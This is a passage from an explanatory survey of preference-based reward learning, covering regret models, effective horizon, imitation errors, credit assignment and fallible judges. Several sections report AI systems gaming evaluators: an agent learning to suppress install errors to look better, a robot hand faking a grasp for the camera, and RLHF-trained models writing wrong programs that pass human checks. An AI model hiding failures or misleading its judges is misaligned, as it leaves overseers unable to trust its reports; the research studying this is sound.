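An action's regret is V\* − Q\*, where V\* is the best expected return from the state and Q\* is the expected return after taking that action and then acting optimally. The clip with less regret is more likely to be preferred. When a win is worth 11, the gamble has a regret of 0, even if it loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. When a win is worth 9, the gamble has a regret of 0.5 and the safe action has a regret of 0. The labels therefore identify the better action in both cases.

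Knox and colleagues tested this on small grids with one safe exit worth 50 and several risky exits, each with equal chances of a win or a loss. For each grid, they generated 3,000 error-free labels from either regret or the sum of rewards, then fitted a reward using the same model that had generated the labels. The table shows how many of the ten grids in each condition produced a nearly optimal policy.

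| Win / loss | Average value of a risky exit | Success with reward sums | Success with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | −24.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 / −50 | 475 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 / −1 | 49.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 / −1,000 | −450 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When the labels based on reward sums contained random errors, the last condition also succeeded in all ten grids, but the second still failed in all of them. These results show that regret labels contain more information about risky choices, but they don't show that people give such labels. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human preferences better, but they collected them in a deterministic task. They suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which they use.

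Some deterministic tests can't distinguish the two models. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the models make identical predictions when both clips have deterministic transitions, start in the same state and run to the end of the episode.

Regret also assumes that the agent will act optimally after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) argues that this assumption can produce catastrophically bad policies, because trained agents are rarely optimal. For example, a narrow ledge may be the best route for a walker that never slips but the worst for one that often does. In the paper's human study, priming people changed their preferences, which suggests that labels depend partly on what the labeller believes the agent can do.

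Another difficulty arises when the clips come from agents of different skill. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that some regret methods assume that an optimal agent produced every clip, and so attribute the effects of poor actions to chance. Their method also uses a record of which policy produced each clip. They tested it on six Meta-World tasks with clips from policies that succeeded 20% or 50% of the time. With one comparison per clip, its average success rate was 66%, compared with 40% for an earlier regret method without the record and 58% for a method that fits an ordinary reward first.

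A program generated those labels from estimated regret, which may favour a regret method. The experiment also varied the skill of the policies rather than the randomness of the environment, so it is weaker evidence about luck. Cho and colleagues add that the problem does not show up in language-model training, because the next state is just the prompt plus the response.

### When noise helps

Randomness does not always make preference learning harder. Freire and colleagues varied the amount of noise in NoisyObs, the task where an agent has to find the centre of a grid from observations that include irrelevant random numbers. They used a seven-by-seven grid and trained the agent 24 times at each noise level. The average return was higher with 50 random numbers than with 5 or 500. With 5, results varied widely between runs, and with 500 even the best runs did worse.

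The grid is deterministic, so this result concerns noisy observations, not random dynamics. Freire and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the agent's behaviour varied. The labeller compares clips of the policy in training. If the policy settles on one behaviour too early, the clips in every comparison look nearly the same and the learned reward stops improving. Noise delays this, but too much noise makes the goal harder to learn.

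Their other experiments fit this explanation. All three remedies they tried on Branching also improved the results on NoisyObs. Occasional random actions in the recorded clips gave the most stable results across all the tasks. These actions add variety only to the clips being compared, so the agent benefits without having to learn from noisier observations.

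## Short horizons

An episode of Hopper can last 1,000 steps, which looks like a long task. But length can mean three different things:

- Episode length: the number of steps from the start until the environment resets.
- Clip length: the number of steps a judge sees before giving a label.
- Effective horizon: how far ahead an agent has to look to act well.

Even with a 1,000-step limit, a testbed can have short episodes, show labellers short clips, and require little planning ahead. An untrained Hopper robot soon falls over, so its early episodes probably last only a couple of dozen steps. Christiano and colleagues' labellers saw only one or two seconds of behaviour at a time. A robot that lands badly usually falls within a stride or two, so it can learn a good gait without planning much further ahead, and the rest of the episode repeats the same short problem.

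### Measuring the effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, define the effective horizon through a simple algorithm that chooses the actions of an episode one at a time. For each choice, it tries every possible sequence of the next *k* actions, follows each sequence with random play, repeats this *m* times and averages the returns. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence. With *A* available actions and an episode of *T* steps, the number of steps of experience it needs is

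$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

The effective horizon is the smallest value of *k* + log_A *m* that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. In the worst case, an algorithm has to try about half of all possible action sequences, which takes roughly *T* × *A*^*T*/2 steps.

In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In the worst case, learning to play the first 50 steps would take about 10²⁵ steps of experience. But the game's effective horizon is at most 10.2, and two standard learning algorithms found the best policy in under 1.5 million steps.

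Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every state of 155 deterministic tasks from Atari, the Procgen video games and MiniGrid gridworlds, with horizons of 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by looking one action ahead and choosing the action that gave the best average return when followed by random play. This strategy was optimal in 80 of the 95 tasks that PPO solved and in 24 of the 60 that it didn't.

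A late reward doesn't necessarily make the effective horizon long. Suppose every correct action earns a point, but the agent receives all its points at the end. If it then plays randomly, an agent whose first move was correct still finishes one point ahead, on average, of one whose first move was wrong, so the agent can find the right first move by averaging over enough random episodes. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, as in Freire and colleagues' Branching task, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode.

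These figures are for the true reward. A learned reward can shorten the effective horizon by giving credit for useful intermediate steps, or lengthen it by leaving out that credit. The analysis also covers only deterministic tasks with a fixed list of actions, so it doesn't give a figure for Hopper.

### How copying errors compound

Length also makes the compounding errors of behavioural cloning worse. Suppose a cloned policy takes a wrong action with probability ε at each step while it is in states the expert visits. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and loses a point at that step and every later one. A first mistake at step *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1 points and happens with probability at most ε. Adding up the steps gives an expected loss of at most

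$$\epsilon\,\big[T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big] = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}$$

The loss can therefore grow with the square of the episode's length. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the usual version of this result, a bound of *T*²ε, in 2010.

For ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the formula gives a loss of 50.5 points out of 100. The exact loss is about 37, because a first mistake at step *t* requires *t* − 1 correct steps before it. A policy that recovered immediately from every mistake would lose one point. Over 200 steps, the loss without recovery rises to about 114, and the loss with recovery rises to 2.

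*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from self-driving cars. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking the next moment, so a learner can predict most of the recorded actions by repeating the previous one. When the learner drives, one mistaken touch of the brake then leads to another. *UI-Copilot* (2026) describes a similar problem for agents that operate a computer screen if they train on recorded histories but have to act on their own.

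One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the states the learner actually reaches. The loss is then at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. The method takes a lot of the expert's time, and people find it hard to give the right steering command for a car they aren't driving.

### Three regimes

The worst case doesn't always occur. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes of covariate shift, which is the difference between the states in the demonstrations and the states the learner meets:

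- Easy: the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. With enough demonstrations, ε falls towards zero, and the loss falls with it.
- Goldilocks: the learner can't copy the expert exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. If the learner visits no state more than *C* times as often as the expert does, plain copying loses at most *TCu*ε. A simulator can remove the factor *C* by showing which demonstrations to weight more heavily.
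- Hard: the learner can't copy the expert exactly, and it reaches states that the demonstrations never show. It can't learn to recover from them without asking the expert.

They place the common simulated benchmarks in the easy regime. The table compares experts with policies cloned from 25 of their demonstrations, with results averaged over seven training runs.

| Task | Expert | Cloned policy |
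|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −78 |
| MountainCar | −100 | −108 |
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker | 5,496 | 5,349 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,487 | 4,605 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

Even the gap on Ant is smaller than the spread of the cloned policy's scores. Errors can still compound on these tasks when demonstrations are scarce, as Ho and Ermon's results on Hopper show. But a method designed to prevent compounding errors can't show much benefit where cloning already matches the expert.

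The experts in these tests are neural networks, so they are unusually easy for another neural network to copy. A human expert may rely on things the learner can't observe, in which case no amount of data would bring the error rate to zero.

### When the horizon penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the loss need not grow with the square of the episode length, even with limited data. They argue that the chance of the expert and the copy disagreeing anywhere in an episode is the same whichever of them is in control, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. The expert's recordings therefore show how often the copy will leave the expert's path.

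A copy of the expert with a 1% error rate, spread evenly over the steps, would differ from the expert at least once in 63% of 100-step demonstrations. It has practically no chance of matching every step of 25 such demonstrations. If the learner can represent a policy that does match them, training will favour that policy.

For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, this gives

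$$\text{loss} \le \frac{8R \,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *n* is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and *R* is the range of possible total rewards. The length *T* does not appear. If an episode earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, length makes no difference. If each step can earn up to a point, *R* equals *T*, and the loss grows in proportion to length.

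| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of the loss with length |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell's worst case | fixed error rate in the expert's states, no recovery | *T*² |
| Expert labels the learner's states | fixed error rate in those states, limited cost per mistake | *T* |
| Goldilocks regime, plain copying | fixed error rate, the expert visits all the learner's states, limited cost per mistake | *T*, multiplied by *C* |
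| Foster and colleagues | the learner can copy a consistent expert exactly and uses one policy for all steps | none on a fixed reward scale, otherwise *T* |

The penalty can return if any of the last row's assumptions fails. For example, if the expert's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, unless mistakes are easy to correct.

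Foster and colleagues also varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps, rescaling the rewards so that the expert always scored about 1. The copy's loss stayed flat on Walker and fell slightly on the Atari game BeamRider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data. It rose on a language task where the model had to close brackets in the correct order. A longer string of brackets requires a more complicated policy, while a longer episode of Walker mostly requires more of the same walking.

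### One label for many steps

In preference learning, longer clips make the labels harder to interpret. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only each clip's total reward, a label changes the estimated reward of every step in the clip equally. If a robot stumbles at step 400 of a 1,000-step recording and loses the comparison, the label counts against all 1,000 steps. Identifying the step responsible, which is called credit assignment, requires other comparisons.

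Suppose a judge compares two clips and always prefers the one with more good steps, picking at random if they tie. At one step, clip A is good and clip B is bad. Every other step in either clip is good or bad with equal probability. With one-step clips, the judge always picks A. With 25 steps, the clip length in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, the judge picks A 61% of the time, and with 1,000 steps about 52%. Learning the value of that one step therefore takes about 40 times as many labels with 1,000-step clips as with 25-step clips, although each label also covers 40 times as much behaviour.

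When there are too few labels, many different reward functions fit all of them. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) notes that training then picks one arbitrarily, and that the chosen function may score new behaviour incorrectly.

Small errors also add up. Suppose the learned reward overvalues one kind of movement by 0.01 per step. Over a 25-step clip the error is 0.25, which changes a predicted preference only from 50% to 56%, so it is hard to detect from the labels. Over a 1,000-step episode the error is 10, which could easily outweigh the reward for finishing the task. Random errors would partly cancel out, but training a policy to maximise the learned reward pushes it towards states where that reward is too high.

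Short clips make credit assignment easier but can hide the consequences of an action. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories because total reward predicts people's preferences between short clips less well than regret does. This makes credit assignment harder but is meant to avoid training on the wrong model of preferences.

Researchers can also label individual steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that reward models trained on step labels were better at choosing among a language model's solutions than those trained on outcome labels, whatever the amount of data. However, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that outcome labels need not be fundamentally harder to learn from if the data covers the relevant behaviour well. The advantage of step labels may still be large in practice. *The Deterministic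 Horizon* (2026) gives a formula by which they require 6.7 times fewer examples for a 20-step chain of reasoning and 21.7 times fewer for 100 steps.

*TraCeS* (2025) tested the harder case on simulated robots by learning a cost for each step from a single safety label at the end of each episode. With 5,000 labelled episodes, the results were generally worse than with labels at several checkpoints, but still usable on several tasks. On Half-Cheetah, the standard deviation of the final cost was larger than its average.

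A policy has its own credit-assignment problem even when the final score is correct. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) trained a small language model on household tasks in a text game, rewarding it only for finishing a task. The model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that needed at most four actions and 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. Between 39% and 47% of the training attempts were partial successes, which received zero reward, the same as complete failures.

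Discounting later rewards can make this worse. *ProCredit* (2026) found that discounting led agents to take fewer turns, which hardly affected success on easy tasks but reduced it on medium and hard ones. A testbed with only short tasks would not show this drop.

### Conversations and single answers

Most preference training of language models avoids these problems by making the task one step long, so the episode ends after a single answer. The answer may contain thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), but nobody replies partway through. *DIAL* (2025) describes RLHF as generally limited to single turns. Single-turn comparisons are also convenient because the judge can read two answers to the same prompt, and nobody has to play the user for the rest of the conversation.

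A good turn in a conversation can look bad when judged on its own. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chatbot that asks a question because it lacks the information to answer. A judge who doesn't see the user's reply and what the chatbot does with it can't easily tell whether asking was better than answering directly.

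They tested whole-conversation labels on simulated lessons of about ten turns. One language model played a teacher, and another played a student with a preferred way of learning that was hidden from the teacher. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, judged the lessons. For comparison, they trained other teachers on the judge's preferences between two replies at the same point in a lesson, asking it to consider the effect on the whole lesson.

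The judge preferred lessons from whole-conversation RLHF to those from single-turn RLHF 82% of the time when the teacher had 3 billion parameters, but only 55% of the time when it had 770 million. A second method trains the teacher directly on predicted preferences between whole lessons, with no fixed reward. The judge preferred its lessons to those from single-turn RLHF over 90% of the time with the larger teacher and 72% with the smaller one.

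Lang and colleagues also tried continuing the lesson from each of the two replies and judging the results. In a comparison that used a smaller judge, this did no better than judging the replies directly. They suggest that labels collected this way become outdated as training changes how the teacher continues the lesson.

In the other test, a car dealer negotiated with a simulated customer. The second method, using a preference model learned from comparisons of whole negotiations, reached an average price score of 58.6, compared with 58.4 for an agent trained directly on the sale price and 53.2 for RLHF with a fixed learned reward. So one label per conversation can be enough, at least for short conversations with language models as both users and judges.

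*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trained a dialogue agent on predictions of what users would do later, and in a live test, more users kept using it in the long term. But training over several turns doesn't make the reward model more reliable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the reward model's scores kept rising during multi-turn training while results on a separate evaluation first improved and then declined, much as in single-turn training.

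### Judging long agent tasks

Language-model agents now take hundreds of steps on some tasks, and the judge is often another model. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 1,171 pairs of recordings of agents using software tools. Each pair contains a good attempt and a worse but plausible one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent by number of turns.

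| Turns | All judges | Language models that compare both attempts | Reward models that score each attempt separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 58.5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 61.0 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 57.5 | 65.8 | 52.0 |

Overall accuracy rises with recording length up to 20 turns and then falls. The rise may be due more to task type than to length, since many of the shortest recordings test whether the agent notices that no tool fits the request. On recordings of more than 30 turns, the separate reward models did little better than guessing.

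Sorting the pairs by amount of text gives a different ranking. Above 32,000 tokens, several judges did worse than chance, and the language models that read both attempts together got worse most sharply. The longest single attempt has fewer than 30,000 tokens, so this result probably rests on few pairs. A common mistake on planning tasks was to reward an agent for completing the user's original request after the user had changed it.

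*MemoryRewardBench* (2026) also reports that reward models become less accurate as trajectories get longer. *SeekJudge* (2026) found that judges of computer-use agents got worse when given more screenshots, even though the decisive one was always included.

*AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on 1,373 computer-use tasks, drawn from 166 hours of recordings of people. On the hardest set, the best judge, GPT-5.5, had a balanced accuracy of 80.9%, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. Suppose a judge is right 81% of the time on both, and an agent in training succeeds on one attempt in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 81 of the 100 successes and 171 of the 900 failures, so about two-thirds of the attempts it rewards are failures. If the agent succeeded half the time, only 19% of the rewarded attempts would be failures. Agents usually succeed less often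 on longer tasks, so the judge's rewards would be less reliable on those tasks even if its accuracy stayed the same.

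## Goals that a judge can see at a glance

Judges of long recordings make mistakes partly because there is so much to watch, but some goals are hard to judge even in a two-second clip.

A goal is legible if a judge can tell from a clip whether the agent achieved it. The clip has to show whatever makes the behaviour good or bad, and the judge has to be able to tell the difference. The standard testbeds nearly always meet both conditions. Anyone can see whether a robot is running to the right or has fallen over, and whether a paddle has hit the ball.

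To tell whether a goal has been met, a judge must see what matters and be able to evaluate it. A beginner at chess sees every piece on the board but may not know who is winning, and an expert can read every word of a research proposal without knowing whether the idea will work. A restaurant guest knows that cooks should wash their hands but can't see into the kitchen. A window would solve the guest's problem, while the chess beginner needs skill, time or advice.

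Reward learning is most useful when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down, so it is reasonable to test it on such goals. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI blog post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, gives the backflip as an example. Labelling took less than an hour, whereas writing a reward function by hand took two hours and produced a clumsier flip. But this success is only weak evidence that reward learning will work on tasks where judging is the hard part.

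### How the classic testbeds keep goals in view

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors written rules for each task. In Hopper, the centre of the robot should move to the right, with its height as a tiebreaker. In Reacher, a green dot on a robot arm should stay close to a red dot. Contractors had to play an Atari game for five minutes before labelling clips of it, because short clips often don't reveal what a game is about.

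These rules restate most of the true reward in terms of what is visible on the screen. The contractors were therefore checking a rule more than expressing a preference, and their results show that people can apply such a rule quickly. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) made judging even easier with an interface that showed labellers the rewards along with the clips. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, had blacked out the Atari score to keep it from the reward network.

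Even with such rules, labellers sometimes could not see part of the goal. Christiano and colleagues dropped the invisible torque penalty, which was fair to the labellers but removed the one part of the goal that they could not have taught. The penalty would still matter on a real robot, whose motors wear out.

In the pendulum task, the cart could leave the screen. The instructions told contractors to expect many "can't tell" answers, which the algorithm discards. They also told contractors that an upright pendulum in view was better than one they couldn't see, which gives the agent a reason to stay in view.

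Qbert's confusing clips were a different problem, since the whole board was visible. Longer clips were often easier to compare in Atari because they gave more context.

The best-known failure involved a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI, the hand instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. Training favoured whatever looked like a grasp from that angle, so the agent didn't need any intention to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. A synthetic labeller that knew the object's coordinates would not have counted this as a grasp, so a test with synthetic labels would not have revealed the problem.

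### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of failure mathematically. In their model, the agent knows the full state but the judge sees only part of it. The judge forms a belief about what happened and prefers the clip with the higher expected return under that belief. If the learning algorithm assumes that the judge saw everything, it learns

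$$R_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, R(\tau')$$

Here R(τ) is the true return of trajectory τ, o(τ) is what the judge sees when τ happens, and B is the probability the judge then assigns to each trajectory τ′ that could have produced that observation. The policy therefore learns to produce trajectories that look good to the judge.

The judge overestimates a trajectory when R_obs is higher than R and underestimates it when R_obs is lower. Lang, Foote and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

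- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better to the judge than the best policy does, and the judge overestimates it by more on average.
- Overjustification: the judge underestimates the policy by less on average, but its true return is lower, because the agent gives up something of value to make a good impression.

A doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work is overjustifying. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

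Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that a trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when three conditions hold: any given state always looks the same to the judge, the policy isn't truly best, and no truly best policy looks best to the judge.

In their main example, an agent sets up software on a user's computer. Installing the graphics drivers earns 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the graphics card, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure does not appear in the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses 6 points instead of 5.

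When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the user considers these equally likely, they estimate an expected return of −2. Suppose the installation works half the time.

| Policy | True return | Return as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
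| Try CUDA and log any error | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3.0 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors, even though the user already suspects that failures occurred in half of all silent logs. The agent benefits from hiding errors until that suspected share rises above 5/6, or about 83%.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite failure. Suppose the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, and the user is 90% sure that a silent log hides an error. Stopping after the drivers is the best choice, with a return of 1, but its log is silent, so the user values it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. The user correctly values trying CUDA with full logging at −2.5, and values hiding errors at about −2.9. The agent therefore tries CUDA with full logging, even though the installation will probably fail.

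Lang, Foote and colleagues trained rewards on simulated labels from such users, and the agents behaved this way. When they then gave the learning algorithm a correct model of the user's beliefs, it learned the best policy in three of four cases, although they attributed one of the three to luck. The model did not help with the example in the table. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the labels can't determine separate values for the two. In larger tasks, nobody would know the judge's beliefs exactly.

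### Training against hurried judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with real people. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024, to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answers, and to write short programs. Both tasks had known answers.

For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to general comparisons between chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

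People then judged 250 answers to each task from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten programmers, all students, had ten minutes per program and could run it. The table gives the change in approval in percentage points, and the other rates in percent before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that judges approved |
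|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. When the researchers instead trained models on actual correctness, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

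Before training, the models' incorrect programs typically failed the first of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, but after training they could pass all of them. The trained models' incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, only the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried, even though it passed just 27% of the benchmark's own tests and the earlier model's program passed 58%.

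Later work has undercut part of this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code. The reward model for the questions never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded plausible. They report that in about 86–88% of examples, the passage given to the language model was cut too short for anyone to work out the answer from it. When they fixed these problems in the version trained on general chatbot comparisons, they found no evidence for the original claim.

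Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other two experiments, though the missing passages make both sets of question results doubtful. They also say they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The programming result is the strongest that remains, but its reward was a stand-in for human judges. It shows that a model trained to pass the checks people usually make can learn to pass them without solving the problem. Neither study settles how often this happens with a well-built reward model.

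### Labellers that see everything

A synthetic labeller looks up the true reward, so every goal is perfectly legible to it, even one that depends on torques. The B-Pref benchmark of Lee and colleagues makes such labellers less perfect. It has six:

| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | picks at random, with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry formula |
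| Mistake | gives the oracle's answer but reverses it 10% of the time |
| Skip | gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | calls a tie if the two clips are close |
| Myopic | gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |

In a 50-step clip, the myopic labeller gives the first step less than 1% of the weight of the last.

Lee and colleagues tested PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, and PEBBLE, which stores the agent's past experience and recalculates the rewards in it each time the learned reward changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal labellers. The poor results with wrong labels mentioned earlier came from the stochastic and mistake labellers. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most environments, with the largest advantage on the robot-arm tasks. Training PEBBLE to allow for some wrong labels, with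 the same adjustment Christiano and colleagues had used, helped only marginally.

On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the skip and equal labellers gave better results than the oracle. The oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost the same, so the reward network may fit differences that don't matter.

All six labellers in B-Pref start from the true reward, so the benchmark tests the effect of careless judging but not of a poor view. The mistake labeller's errors don't depend on what happens in the clips. If it answered each question three times with independent errors, the majority answer would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But three people who watched the robot hand from the same bad angle would all make the same mistake. A policy can also learn to exploit a mistake that always occurs in the same situation, but not one that occurs at random.

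Human labels usually do somewhat worse than synthetic ones when researchers compare them on the same task. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human labels per Atari game, and these often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. They suggest the difference may come from labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated labels on certain stages of training. The gap was smaller on the offline robot datasets described earlier, and human labels did better than synthetic ones on Ant and Enduro.

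These comparisons all come from tasks with visible goals, so they don't show how large the gap would be elsewhere. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some idea. Judges' verdicts correlated more strongly with other judges' verdicts (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49), so agreement between labellers is not good evidence that a goal is legible.

### Vision-language models as judges

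Researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which process images and text, to judge an agent's behaviour. A common method converts a recording and a written instruction into two lists of numbers and rewards the agent according to how similar the lists are. This reward is easy to compute, but it can be high even when the agent hasn't carried out the instruction.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how such models fail. They took recordings paired with matching instructions, then made them mismatch, for example by reversing the video, cutting off half of it, swapping the order of two subtasks or adding "do not" to the instruction. The models still gave high similarity scores. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine could therefore earn reward just for picking up the tool.

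They then trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge, a MiniGrid task with a sequence of instructions, and Crafter, a 2D game similar to Minecraft. All agents received the sparse task reward. Some also received an exploration reward for new observations, a reward from a judge, or both. One judge looked only at the current frame, and the other looked at changes over the recording. The table gives scores on the true task.

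| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Single-frame judge | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Judge of changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Filtered single-frame judge and exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Filtered judge of changes and exploration | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Without the filter, agents scored lower with either judge than with no judge. Much of the problem was false positives, meaning rewards for behaviour that didn't fulfil the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, but it also earned reward for falling off cliffs.

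Huang and colleagues built two artificial judges to compare the harm from false positives and missed successes. One failed to reward some of the correct subgoals. The other rewarded every correct subgoal but also gave a small one-time reward in some of the wrong places. The false rewards did more harm than the missing ones, because a false reward encourages the agent to go the wrong way, while an agent that misses a reward can still find the next one.

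Their filter gives a reward only once, and only when the similarity is very high. It also reduces the reward for any instruction that the judge marks as fulfilled unusually often. Combining the filtered reward with the exploration reward beat exploration alone by more than 50% in Montezuma's Revenge, but only slightly in MiniGrid. In Crafter, the agents still did much worse than with exploration alone.

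The tests used similarity models from 2021 and 2022, and newer models that can reason about a recording step by step may make fewer of these mistakes. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that very sparse task rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives. Their MiniGrid results show that how easily a goal can be recognised depends on the judge as well as the goal. People easily follow MiniGrid's coloured shapes, but the models often failed to detect when the agent had reached its target, which Huang and colleagues attribute to drawings that look unlike the models' training images.

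### Tools, time and assistance

Judges can check more than a glance shows by replaying a recording, running a program, looking from another angle or asking an AI system for help. OpenAI's white lines were a simple tool of this kind and they worked, but someone first had to notice the false grasp. More time also helps. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so careful readers could answer the questions.

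The programming judges had a tool and some time, but training the model still made them less accurate. They worked slightly harder on the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds instead of 540 and writing more varied tests. However, ten minutes isn't long for a difficult program, and the experiment did not include more skilled judges or longer time limits.

AI assistants can break a task into parts, write test cases, criticise an answer or debate it with another model. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had rarely tested such methods on subtle errors that mislead people. They tested an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it did little better than chance on the models in their study. A similar detector had been almost perfect at recognising faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its work.

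Lang, Foote and colleagues suggest combining many cheap labels from judges who see only part of what happened with a few expensive ones from judges who see everything. They also suggest letting the judge question the agent about what the judge can't see. Such questioning works only if the agent answers truthfully, and they describe ensuring that as an unsolved problem.

A testbed could measure how much any of this help matters. In the grasping task, a synthetic labeller could answer from one camera's image alone, while researchers graded the agent on whether it actually held the object. They could then give the labeller a second camera and see how many more of the apparent grasps were real.

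## Datasets in which almost any reward works

A judge's accuracy matters only if the agent's behaviour depends on the learned reward. That dependence can be very weak in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset and can't try out new actions.

### Pessimism

An offline algorithm has to estimate the value of actions missing from its data. Some of these estimates will be far too high, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick those. An online agent would try the action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it. Most offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, which means treating whatever the data don't cover as bad. Some subtract a penalty for rare or unseen actions, and others keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

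If the recordings come mostly from competent behaviour, a policy can do most of the task by staying close to that behaviour. For example, if a delivery company trains a policy on recordings of its careful drivers, the policy will drive fairly well whatever its reward, as long as it avoids anything those drivers never did.

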